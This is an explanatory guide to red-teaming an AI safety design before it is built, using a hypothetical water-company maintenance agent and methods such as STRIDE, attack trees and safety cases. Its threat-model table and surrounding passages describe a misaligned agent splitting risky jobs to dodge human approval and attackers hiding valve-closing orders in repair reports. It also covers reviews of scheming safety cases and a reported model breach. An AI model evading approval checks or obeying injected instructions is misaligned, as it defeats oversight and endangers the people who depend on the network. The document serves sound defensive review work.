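# Red-team review of an AI safety architecture before it is built

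## What is reviewed, and why before it is built

A red-team review of an AI safety architecture is an organised attempt to find flaws in a plan for keeping an AI system from causing harm, while the plan is still a set of documents. The architecture consists of the planned safeguards and the way they depend on one another. The safeguards are software that blocks certain actions, limits on what the system can reach, people who check its decisions, and the procedures those people follow when something goes wrong. Reviewers look for ways an attacker, a mistake or a breakdown could get past all of these safeguards. They write down each flaw and give the list to the people who must change the plan or defend it. The method draws on military planning, software engineering, industrial safety and computer security, and most of the evidence about how well it works comes from those fields too.

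### The water-network agent

Suppose a regional water company wants an AI agent (a program that uses a trained model to issue commands, not just answer questions) to schedule maintenance on its network. The agent would decide when to take a pump out of service, reroute water around it and book the repair crew. The company has not started building it.

Its plan contains five safeguards. A command filter blocks any command that matches a list of forbidden ones. A permission service records which equipment the agent may operate and at what hours, and refuses everything else. High-risk commands wait until a human operator approves or rejects them. A log records every command, refusal and approval. A stop switch, which operators sign in to through the permission service, disconnects the agent from the control system.

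The company's engineers expect the agent to send 1,200 approval requests a day. Two operators can each examine 150 a day, or 300 in total, and the plan has no rule for the other 900.

### The working vocabulary

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as a team formed to subject an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous challenge. For the water company, the team could be a pump engineer and a security specialist from outside the project. They work from a threat model, which is a stated account of what could be harmed, who or what could harm it, the abilities and access they would have, and the routes they could use. One entry might describe a contractor who has stolen an operator's password and uses the approval screen to shut down a district's pumps.

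The word "hazard" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. Thomas (2013), teaching a method of hazard analysis known as STPA, defined it as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For example, it is a hazard if both pumps that supply a hospital's water are off, and the loss comes if a fire then breaks out. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online systems-engineering reference, reproduces a looser definition from the US military's system-safety standard, which covers any real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned harmful event. Thomas's version suits a design review better, because the company running the pumps can control them but not the fires.

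A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The water company's objective might be that the agent never cuts off a hospital, and its argument might be that an operator examines every command that could do so. The staffing figures would be the evidence, and the scope would be this one network with two operators at work. Developers in some industries write such a case before they build the system and revise it afterwards. Here the reviewers would already have a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the argument, because 300 is less than 1,200.

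They would record that as a finding, which describes one flaw, how it leads to harm and which assumption fails, rates its severity (how bad the consequence would be, regardless of likelihood) and proposes a change. Here, a dangerous command reaches a valve because it was among the 900 requests that nobody had time to read. The false assumption is that someone has examined every approved request.

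A mitigation removes a flaw or makes the resulting harm less likely or less severe. AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to US defence procurement, ranks elimination above reduction. Removing the agent's access to the hospital's main valve eliminates one way of losing the supply, whereas requiring approval before the agent closes the valve only makes that loss less likely. The danger left after mitigation is the residual risk. For example, an attentive operator may still misread a request, and a named person, perhaps the head of operations, must accept that risk in writing or refuse to run the agent.

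### Three activities with one name

In AI, "red-teaming" mostly means attacking a finished model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites a typical definition for language models, in which participants interact with the model under test to uncover incorrect or harmful behaviour. At the water company, testers would feed the trained agent misleading repair reports to see whether it issued a dangerous command, and would learn how that model behaved in those trials.

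Attacking a prototype safeguard is a different job, and it can be done before the model exists. The company could build the command filter alone and ask a few engineers to get a forbidden command through it, for instance by splitting the command into two harmless-looking halves. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, describes a military parallel. Small groups of young officers and civilian engineers, working without classified information, designed devices to defeat American missile defences. They often built the devices, and several flew in tests. The task force could not tell whether the exercise had much effect on the missile-defence programme.

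People who know how such systems go wrong can attack a plan using only its documents. The Defense Science Board counted both surrogate adversaries and devil's advocates as red teams, because both deliberately challenge the plans and assumptions of the organisation that employs them. The UK Ministry of Defence separates the two and reserves "red cell" for a team that plays the adversary. A review of a plan needs both roles, and the same reviewer may play the contractor with the stolen password and then ask why the engineers believe that an operator can examine 150 requests.

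In computer security, the term usually means something different again. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a group that emulates an adversary's attack on an enterprise and demonstrates the results "in an operational environment". So when a company announces that it has red-teamed a system, readers don't yet know what was attacked. A good result in one kind of red-teaming is also weak evidence of a good result in another. For example, the finished agent might refuse every harmful instruction in testing even though nobody at the company is assigned to read its log.

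### What reviewers can learn from a plan

That last gap is an unassigned duty, and reviewers can see it on paper because the plan includes a log but gives no one the task of reading it. They can find missing safeguards the same way. If an operator uses the stop switch when the agent is halfway through a sequence of valve changes, the agent stops and the valves stay where they are, but the plan has no step that returns the network to a safe setting. Simple arithmetic shows that the approval queue rests on a false assumption. Drawing the connections reveals a shared dependency. Operators reach the stop switch through the permission service, so a fault in that service could disable the limit on the agent and the means of stopping it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that the designers had counted as independent.

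Majumdar and colleagues propose that reviewers ask questions of this kind at the design stage, including how components might interact in unexpected ways, how someone could corrupt or intercept the data passing between them, and whether users will come to rely on the system too much. They also want reviewers to challenge whether the planned oversight is sufficient, able to survive failures, and practical, which oversight by the two operators is not.

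Reviewers cannot tell from the design how the trained model will behave. For example, a diagram of the water network doesn't show whether the agent will learn to break one high-risk job into ten commands that each fall below the approval threshold, or how often it would do so. Reviewers can only assume that it might, and ask which safeguard would still hold. The answer depends on that assumption, so it can guide the design but cannot predict what the agent will do. The figure of 150 requests per operator is also an estimate, and only a trial with real operators would show whether they keep up that rate in the eighth hour of a shift.

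The case for reviewing early rests partly on what cannot be tried later. The Defense Science Board saw a particular use for red teams where there is little opportunity to try things out, and gave the nuclear weapons stockpile as its example. A water company cannot rehearse a regional outage on its customers either. Commitment is the other reason. Staff of the US Joint Forces Command told the task force that they needed red teams before large amounts of money, and with the money egos and careers, had gone into a concept. (Engineers commonly add that late fixes cost more.)

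The Defense Science Board also warned that a red team that reviews a promising idea too early and too harshly may condemn it before anyone has worked it out. All of this is the judgement of experienced people, not a measurement. The board's chairman called the department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the red team to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. From the early 1970s, a US Navy programme looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The Defense Science Board attributed the programme's long life to, among other things, access to the details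 of the target, independence to criticise, and direct access to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes.

Attacking plans themselves later became a formal military discipline. The US Army founded a school for it in 2004 and closed it in 2021 without designating a successor, according to an article in the defence outlet War on the Rocks. The article's author had served on a US Central Command red team that was meant to expose flawed logic before it "hardened into the command's war plans". The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* reported that in 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that independent experts critique operations during planning.

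Software engineers developed a similar practice, but without an adversary. At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan introduced formal inspection of designs and code, in which a small group with fixed roles works through a document and records its defects before others build on it.

Hazard analysis is older, and most of its traditional techniques date from more than fifty years ago, according to the *STPA Primer*. They all aim to identify the scenarios that lead to hazards, and so to losses, so that engineers can eliminate or control them (Leveson, 2013). Leveson criticizes the older techniques for concentrating on components that fail, when many causes of accidents involve no failure. In the approval queue, for example, a dangerous command can go through even when the software works and both operators do their jobs properly.

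Security engineers review systems with a hostile person in mind. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. In threat modelling, which Microsoft engineers did much to make routine from the late 1990s, designers consider attackers while the system is still being designed. They draw its parts and the data that pass between them, and ask what an attacker could do at each point where data pass from one part to another.

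### The dispute over borrowed terms

Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted this vocabulary without the discipline behind it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call the result "safety revisionism". They write about military AI, but their argument is general.

They object to the order in which developers set safety standards and make safety cases. In established practice, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate in a given use, analysts turn that into a threshold, and developers then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead refers to a robustness target based on a safety case, so the safety case helps set the standard it should meet.

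In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the word to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such probing cannot support a safety requirement unless someone has stated where the system will work and what it could damage there. They also argue that it should not replace older methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They fear that the officials responsible for risk will hear familiar words and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

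The thresholds they mean are numerical. One established scale, the safety integrity level, limits how often a protective function may fail when needed, and its lowest level allows failure on at most 10% of occasions. Suppose the water company's operators approve the 900 requests they cannot examine, and dangerous requests are spread evenly among the 1,200. Approval then fails for at least 75% of dangerous requests. Engineers normally apply the scale to automatic equipment and not to people, so the comparison is rough, but 75% is far above the 10% limit.

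Majumdar and colleagues accept much of the complaint about red-teaming. They agree that it has narrowed to finding flaws in models, and that testing something already built misses the pre-emptive criticism red-teaming was meant to provide. They would keep the term but add system-level red-teaming, in seven stages from inception to retirement, to the probing of the model itself. At inception, reviewers would ask whether the problem needs AI and make the sponsors state what the system must never be allowed to do. Such a review has the context that Khlaaf and Myers West find missing, because it concerns a particular network with known operators and a list of losses to prevent.

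This seems to me-free ground for agreement on red-teaming, though a limited one.

*(Correction: the one-line paragraph above is a drafting error and should be deleted. The section continues here.)*

The answer still has two weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues admit that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and their paper proposes the method without testing it. The answer also doesn't settle where to set risk thresholds. Reviewers cannot learn how many interrupted hospital supplies a region should tolerate by attacking the water company's plan. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to settle such questions, and technologists only to estimate the risks. In their illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event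 with at least 1,000 deaths. A figure like that gives reviewers something definite to test the argument against, but the developer may be the one who chose it.

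## Preparing the review: documents, threat model and reviewers

Reviewers who receive only the plan for the water company's five safeguards would soon have to guess what the company counts as a failure and what else the agent connects to. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how much work such guessing makes in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers had little contact with the company and had to reconstruct several things it could have given them, including a system model that was missing from the safety case. Their advice on what to ask for comes from reviewing a case about a finished model,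 but most of it applies equally to a plan.

### What reviewers need in writing

Reviewers need to know which decision their review will inform. The water company's board might be deciding whether to pay for the agent or, a year later, whether to connect it to working pumps. For the funding decision, reviewers should concentrate on flaws that would be expensive to remove later, such as a stop switch that depends on the permission service. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, so anyone who regards it as research can dismiss some of their criticisms as irrelevant.

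A system model describes the parts of the system and how they interact, and marks the boundary of what the review covers. The water company's engineers might draw that boundary around the agent and its safeguards and leave out the maintenance database where the agent reads repair reports. Nobody would then ask who can write to the database. Barrett and colleagues' own system model has eleven components, including the agent's memory, the software that assembles its prompts, and the people around it. They distinguish the person who sets the system's task, the person who examines what it does, and the person with authority to stop it. At the water company, the same two operators examine requests and control the stop switch, so they would have to notice an emergency while working through a queue.

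Reviewers also need a description of the operating environment, because the same agent can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. DeepMind wrote that its case covered "internal deployment". Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android. The possible harm differs greatly between the two. For the water company, the description might record that the hospital's tank lasts four hours and that a crew needs up to three hours to reach the main valve at night.

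The engineers should list their assumptions, each with a reason for believing it and an observation that would prove it wrong. The list should include assumptions such as "an operator can examine 150 requests a day" and "contractors do not share passwords". Without a list, reviewers will find only the assumptions they don't share. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to say which parts of their argument they consider weakest, and suggest that reviewers form their own opinion before reading the developers' answer.

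An acceptance criterion sets out what the design must achieve to pass. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. But a developer can reject any finding that rests on a definition it never accepted.

The water company could adopt a simple rule that no single fault or dishonest person may leave the hospital without water for longer than its tank lasts. Reviewers can check that on paper. Suppose a fault in the permission service lets the agent close the main valve and also disables the stop switch. A crew must then open the valve by hand. If the tank lasts four hours and the crew takes three to get there, the company has at most one hour to notice the problem, and nobody has the job of reading the log. The rule doesn't cover two faults at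 once, and somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Finally, the conclusion needs an expiry condition, or people will keep relying on it after the system has changed. DeepMind limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues objected that the limit was not tied to anything measurable. They recommend a new assessment after a model update, a jump in capability, a change in how people use the system, or new information about threats. For the water company, the triggers might be a new model, control over another pumping station, or a shift staffed by only one operator.

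In established safety-critical industries, reviewers would also expect a log of hazards, targets for reducing risk and a plan for testing each safety requirement. Parts of these documents will be blank before the system exists. The company should explain each blank, so that a reviewer who finds no test results knows whether the company is withholding them or has not yet run the tests.

### Building the threat model

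A wrong threat model can make a weak design look strong. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, give the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks and rope, it will learn about its defences against burglars but very little about its defences against a stranger who talks an employee into opening the door.

The losses are the easiest place to begin because they are few and people outside the project can understand them. The hospital or a whole district could lose its water supply. If pressure falls far enough, dirty water can enter the pipes. A pump could also start while someone is repairing it, which engineers thinking about supply might overlook.

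For each loss, reviewers then ask who or what could cause it. It could be an outside attacker who intends harm or a careless user who makes a mistake. The model can also err, for example by misreading a work order, or it can be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal the company did not intend, such as finishing jobs on time regardless of what the operators would have decided. The difference between error and misalignment matters because a misaligned model might try to get around a safeguard, which a model that only makes mistakes usually won't do.

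Abilities and access need separate entries. A skilled programmer may have no way into the network, while a contractor with an account may have no technical skill. Some abilities also come from the software around the model. A model that could not work out the approval rules may find them in a record of past approvals that the software adds to its prompt. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that memory and tools can give a deployed system knowledge that the model lacked when its developers tested it alone.

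The last step is to trace a route from each actor to a loss. The water company's first draft might look like this.

| Actor | Abilities | Access | Route | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Writes text that the agent will mistake for an instruction | A contractor's stolen account, which can submit repair reports | Hides an order to close a valve in a report | A district loses water |
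| Careless planner | Knows the pumps but not how the agent uses the schedule | Can edit the maintenance schedule | Enters the wrong pump number, and the agent stops the hospital's only working pump | The hospital loses water |
| Erring model | Plans routine jobs, but sometimes misreads records | Can restart pumps at permitted hours | Takes an unfinished repair for a finished one and restarts the pump | A worker suffers an injury |
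| Misaligned model | Plans many steps ahead and predicts which commands need approval | Can operate valves and read past approvals | Splits a risky job into small commands to avoid a delay | Pressure falls and dirty water enters the pipes |

Reviewers should then trace each route through the safeguards one by one. In the attacker's case, the command filter does not react, because closing a valve is an ordinary command. The permission service allows it because the agent is allowed to operate that valve at that hour. The command goes to the operators as high-risk, but it may be among the 900 requests they have no time to read. The log records the command, but nobody is assigned to read the log. The stop switch works if someone notices in time. The attacker never needs an operator's password, so this route is easier than using a stolen password on the approval screen.

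Some routes to harm begin months earlier. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that see an AI system do good work, give it more freedom and check it less, until they no longer understand what it is doing. After six months without an incident, managers at the water company might reclassify some high-risk commands as routine to shorten the queue. Barrett and colleagues judge this kind of drift highly plausible wherever oversight is not robust. It can happen without an attacker or a misaligned model. They also warn that a harm can fail to fit any single category. For example, a hidden instruction might have little effect on a well-behaved agent but a large effect on one that already tries to avoid approval.

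### The model that will run at launch

Suppose the company expects to launch eighteen months after the review. Today's model may lose track of a job after a few dozen steps, so the engineers might conclude that it could never disguise a large operation as a series of small ones. By launch, they may have replaced it with a model that can. Barrett and colleagues saw this problem in DeepMind's safety case, which relies on the model lacking stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). Developers are working to improve several of the underlying abilities, such as planning, because they make products more useful.

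A threat model's assumptions about AI capabilities can quickly go out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber capabilities, but could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its upcoming Astra model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A threat model that assumed High-rated models would have needed revision before Astra's launch.

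Developers sometimes plan ahead for this reason. Anthropic began preparing stricter safeguards when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, and first applied them to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, to focus on safeguards for more capable future models.

Attackers will have better models too. By launch, a stranger who cannot write a convincing repair report today may have a tool that can, even if the company never changes its own agent.

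The water company can record its forecast as an assumption that, at launch, the agent can plan a job lasting several days, predict which commands operators will approve and recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompting and supporting software may bring out more. The water company needs a similar margin. It should also make the forecast an expiry condition for the review, so that a model whose abilities exceed the forecast triggers a new review.

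If reviewers assume a model that can do anything, every safeguard fails and the designers learn nothing about which one to improve. Limits on access help reviewers avoid this. An agent with no connection to the hospital's main valve cannot close it directly, however well it plans, so reviewers can spend less time predicting the agent's intelligence and more time checking whether the permission service actually blocks its access.

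The threat model must also cover the period before launch if the agent interacts with real equipment during that time. A trial on one live pumping station, for example, needs its own entry. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

### How AI developers describe their threat models

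OpenAI and Anthropic both describe threat modelling in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says it develops scenarios for how severe risks could arise, then chooses evaluations to test them. Its framework covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for every category except manipulation, where it says its methods are at an early stage. When it accepts a risk, it records foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. The water company needs the same kind of expiry condition.

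Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Anthropic promises regular risk reports that explain how these threats relate to its models' abilities and its safeguards. The actors in the policy range from people with an undergraduate science degree to teams backed by leading states. They also include employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, and AI systems that might sabotage Anthropic's own work. The water company could usefully consider insiders in the same way. Its draft includes a careless planner but not a dishonest one, although its acceptance criterion mentions a dishonest person.

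Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was only 18%, and no company exceeded 34%. On risk modelling, which includes setting out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Meta published threat scenarios for the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon.

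Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed had a defined process for discovering new kinds of risk or published severity or probability scores for its risk models. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their own AI models, such as more capable attackers. A threat model that misses such changes will become outdated even if the developer correctly predicts its own AI model's abilities.

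The scores measure what companies put in their frameworks. A company may do better work in private or fail to do what it promised, and a detailed commitment can still describe a poor process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their benchmark aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve assessed. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with a very different third version in February 2026. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

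Even a good framework from a model developer would give the water company only part of what it needs. OpenAI can tell the company how well a model finds software flaws, but its own engineers have to work out which valve would cut off the hospital's water.

### What guidance asks at the design stage

Government guidance has recommended threat modelling for AI systems for several years. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners included it in the design section of their guidelines for secure AI development, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published. That section also covers understanding risks and the trade-offs in choosing a system and a model.

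A newer European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), turns much of this into specific duties. It builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its strategies for reducing them. It must design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. It may give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. It must also analyse threats, and repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting.

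If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, the ETSI standard requires it to design and verify technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. The water company's approval queue would be hard to verify because it leaves 900 requests a day unread.

ETSI distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and some of the provisions most relevant to a design review are only recommendations. One is that organisations should use independent security testers, though this applies to testing, not to examining a plan. Another is that they should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The standard concerns security, so the attacks it names, such as corrupting the training data, are carried out by hostile people. A company could analyse all of these attacks without listing a misaligned model as a threat.

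The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant for developers of the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that signing it is one way for these companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria, and OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its safety framework. The water company would buy a model from such a developer, so the Code would probably affect it only indirectly. The company can still ask its supplier what would invalidate the supplier's conclusion that the model is safe enough, and add the answer to its list of expiry conditions.

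### Choosing the reviewers

A pump engineer and a security specialist would be a good start for the water company, but neither may know how an AI agent behaves when it reads a misleading document. The team also needs a safety engineer, someone who understands AI agents, and preferably someone who has worked at an approval desk at night. The six reviewers led by Barrett had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of the problems on a first reading.

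The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, to produce a single round of comments. They spent part of that time reconstructing missing information. They noticed fundamental gaps very early and wrote that, with closer contact, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing documents before going further. The water company should give its reviewers a day or two to check the documents before the main review begins, and let them refuse to start if the system model or the acceptance criterion is missing.

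Access is a harder problem, because a full map of the network would help a real attacker as much as a reviewer. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers must keep some material confidential, but ask them to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. (METR, which evaluates AI models, worked more closely with Anthropic than this when it reviewed the company's risk reports.) The water company could let reviewers read the map in a locked room and ask them to leave exact locations out of their report. Without the map, they could not check how long a crew needs to reach the valve.

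Reviewers should work alone before they talk to each other. In the DeepMind review, each member read the case separately and wrote down initial doubts. Together, the notes already contained many of the problems that weeks of structured work later developed in detail. That work did not develop a few other good points, such as the point that a model doesn't need to be good at stealth if nobody monitors it effectively. The water company's reviewers should keep their first notes and compare them with the final report. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers map the routes to harm themselves before they see the developer's version, to avoid groupthink. They did not compare their team with one that began by talking, so this advice rests on judgement and experience.

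Reviewers' independence depends on who selects them and what happens to their conclusions. Anthropic plans external review of its risk reports by at least one party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". According to the company's log of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had the power since April 2026 to request such reviews and approve the company's choice of reviewers. That is better than letting managers choose who reviews their own work. But no framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed contained a promise not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. At the water company, the reviewers should report to the board and not to the head of the agent project, who could otherwise soften the report before anyone else reads it.

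### Insiders and outsiders

Employees have some advantages over outside reviewers. They know where the official network map is out of date and which alarms people ignore. They can start immediately, and the company can show them everything. Outsiders may spend weeks learning what an employee could have told them in an hour, and some of their findings will rest on misunderstandings.

However, an employee may ignore that alarm too. Barrett and colleagues argue that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system, and that outsiders can reveal problems an internal team has come to regard as normal. Their review is some evidence for this, because they raised substantive concerns about a case that capable people had written with care. But it was a single review, and no internal team did the same job for comparison. DeepMind had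 also identified several weaknesses itself.

Outsiders can share the designers' assumptions too. A security consultant who has spent twenty years in water companies may, like the staff, see nothing odd in contractors submitting reports through a shared account. Reviewers' assumptions matter more than who employs them, so an outsider from the same profession may be a worse choice than an employee from another department.

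For the water company, I would give outsiders control of the findings and make two or three employees available to answer questions and correct factual errors. Employees who disagree with a finding should not be able to remove it, but they can write a reply for the board to read alongside it. Barrett and colleagues suggest naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case. That would also help, because it is easier to criticise the company's approval queue than a colleague's.

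## Searching the design for hazards and attacks

A reviewer who reads the water company's plan and writes down whatever looks wrong will find some flaws, but won't know how many are left. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft, points out that such a list contains only what the reviewer knows and remembers at the time. Engineers have therefore developed methods for dividing a design into parts and asking the same questions about each. With STRIDE, reviewers follow the data through the system. With an attack tree, they start from an attacker's goal and work out the ways to reach it. With STPA, they examine who gives commands to whom and how each command could do harm.

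### STRIDE: following the data

The name is an acronym of six kinds of threat, each of which breaks a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger signs in as a contractor |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a repair report on its way to the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A contractor denies sending a report from a shared account |
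| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the map of the network |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of false reports buries the urgent ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A planner gains the right to operate valves |

Reviewers begin by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), the data flows between them, and external entities (people and systems the designers do not control). Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which Shostack (2008) describes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* as places where the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. A contractor's repair report crosses a trust boundary when it enters the maintenance database, because the contractor has no right to operate a pump but the agent may operate one after reading the report.

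Reviewers can find flaws before they consider any threats. Hernan and colleagues advise them to check that every data store has someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. In their example, the first diagram of a company's planned sales database shows data going in and none coming out, because the customer never mentioned the people who would read the data. The water company's log has the same flaw.

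The engineers' diagram shows the command filter's list of forbidden commands and the permission service's table of what the agent may operate, but not where either comes from. When the reviewers ask, an engineer explains that both safeguards, which the engineers had counted as separate in their plan, load their settings from one configuration service.

Next, the reviewers go through the diagram element by element. According to Hernan and colleagues, they should consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for every data flow and data store, spoofing and repudiation for every external entity, and all six threats for every process. Shostack adds repudiation for logs, since people may delete records of their actions. If the water company's diagram has four external entities, six processes, three data stores and twelve data flows, the reviewers have 8 + 36 + 9 + 36 = 89 questions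 to answer, plus one for the log. With 25 elements, the diagram is fairly small. Shostack says a typical one at Microsoft has between 10 and 150.

Many of the answers will be unremarkable, but the configuration service deserves some time. Under denial of service, the reviewers ask what happens if it is down when the two safeguards start. The permission service would have an empty table and refuse everything, which is inconvenient but safe. The command filter, however, would have an empty list and block nothing. Under tampering, the reviewers ask what happens if someone replaces the settings with those from an old test, in which the filter forbade nothing and the agent could operate everything. Both safeguards would then let a dangerous command through. An engineer could cause the same failure by loading the wrong file.

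A list of known attacks makes the questions more concrete. Hernan and colleagues checked their sales example against one and found an attack their discussion had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same genuine figures twice. A contractor could likewise resubmit last month's repair report, which might lead the agent to take a healthy pump out of service.

STRIDE works best where data cross from people the company doesn't trust to programs that it does, and is much weaker where nobody is attacking. Shostack explains that the list of threats per element focuses on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and he doesn't claim that it suits everyone. An agent that misreads a work order and stops the wrong pump acts under its own name, within its permissions and on data that nobody has altered, so none of the six threats describes what went wrong. Shostack also calls modelling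 users "tremendously challenging", although leaving them out leads to serious security problems. The diagram shows the operators as a rectangle and leaves out their working hours.

Hernan and colleagues admit that reviewers cannot prove a whole system is secure even if they deal with every threat to every component, because joining components often violates an assumption on which one of them depended. They also know of no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, so a reviewer could answer all 90 questions and still have worked from a bad diagram.

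### Attack trees: finding the cheapest route

An attack tree puts an attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

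Reviewers then give each of the lowest entries a value and work upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker can choose that branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the attacker must pay for every step.

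For the water company, a small tree might look like this, with invented costs.

- Close the hospital's main valve (OR: £3,000)
  - Act through the agent (AND: £3,000)
    - Obtain a contractor's account: £2,000
    - Submit a false report that the agent acts on: £1,000
    - Have the agent's request approved: £0
  - Break into the valve chamber: £8,000
  - Bribe an operator: £40,000

Operator approval is the company's main human safeguard, but it adds nothing to the cost of the attack here because the reviewers assume that operators approve requests they have no time to examine. If operators examined every request properly, the attacker would also have to bribe one of them, and the route through the agent would cost £43,000. But the cost of closing the valve would rise only to £8,000, because the attacker would break into the valve chamber instead.

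Schneier makes the same calculation for the safe. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack rises to only $60,000, presumably the cost of hiring thugs to threaten that person. Reviewers can use a tree this way to compare proposed changes before anyone builds them.

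The values depend on the attacker. Someone willing to go to prison will consider routes that a bored student would not, and an operator with a grudge doesn't need a bribe. Schneier therefore wants reviewers to combine the tree with what they know about each attacker's skill, access, money and attitude to risk. The threat model's table of actors supplies much of this information.

Attack trees are useful for correcting misplaced effort. Schneier's larger example is PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. His tree contained many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as recording the recipient's keystrokes, so longer keys would have made little difference. The water company's engineers could make the same mistake by spending months adding to a list of forbidden commands that still allows the ordinary command to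 close the main valve.

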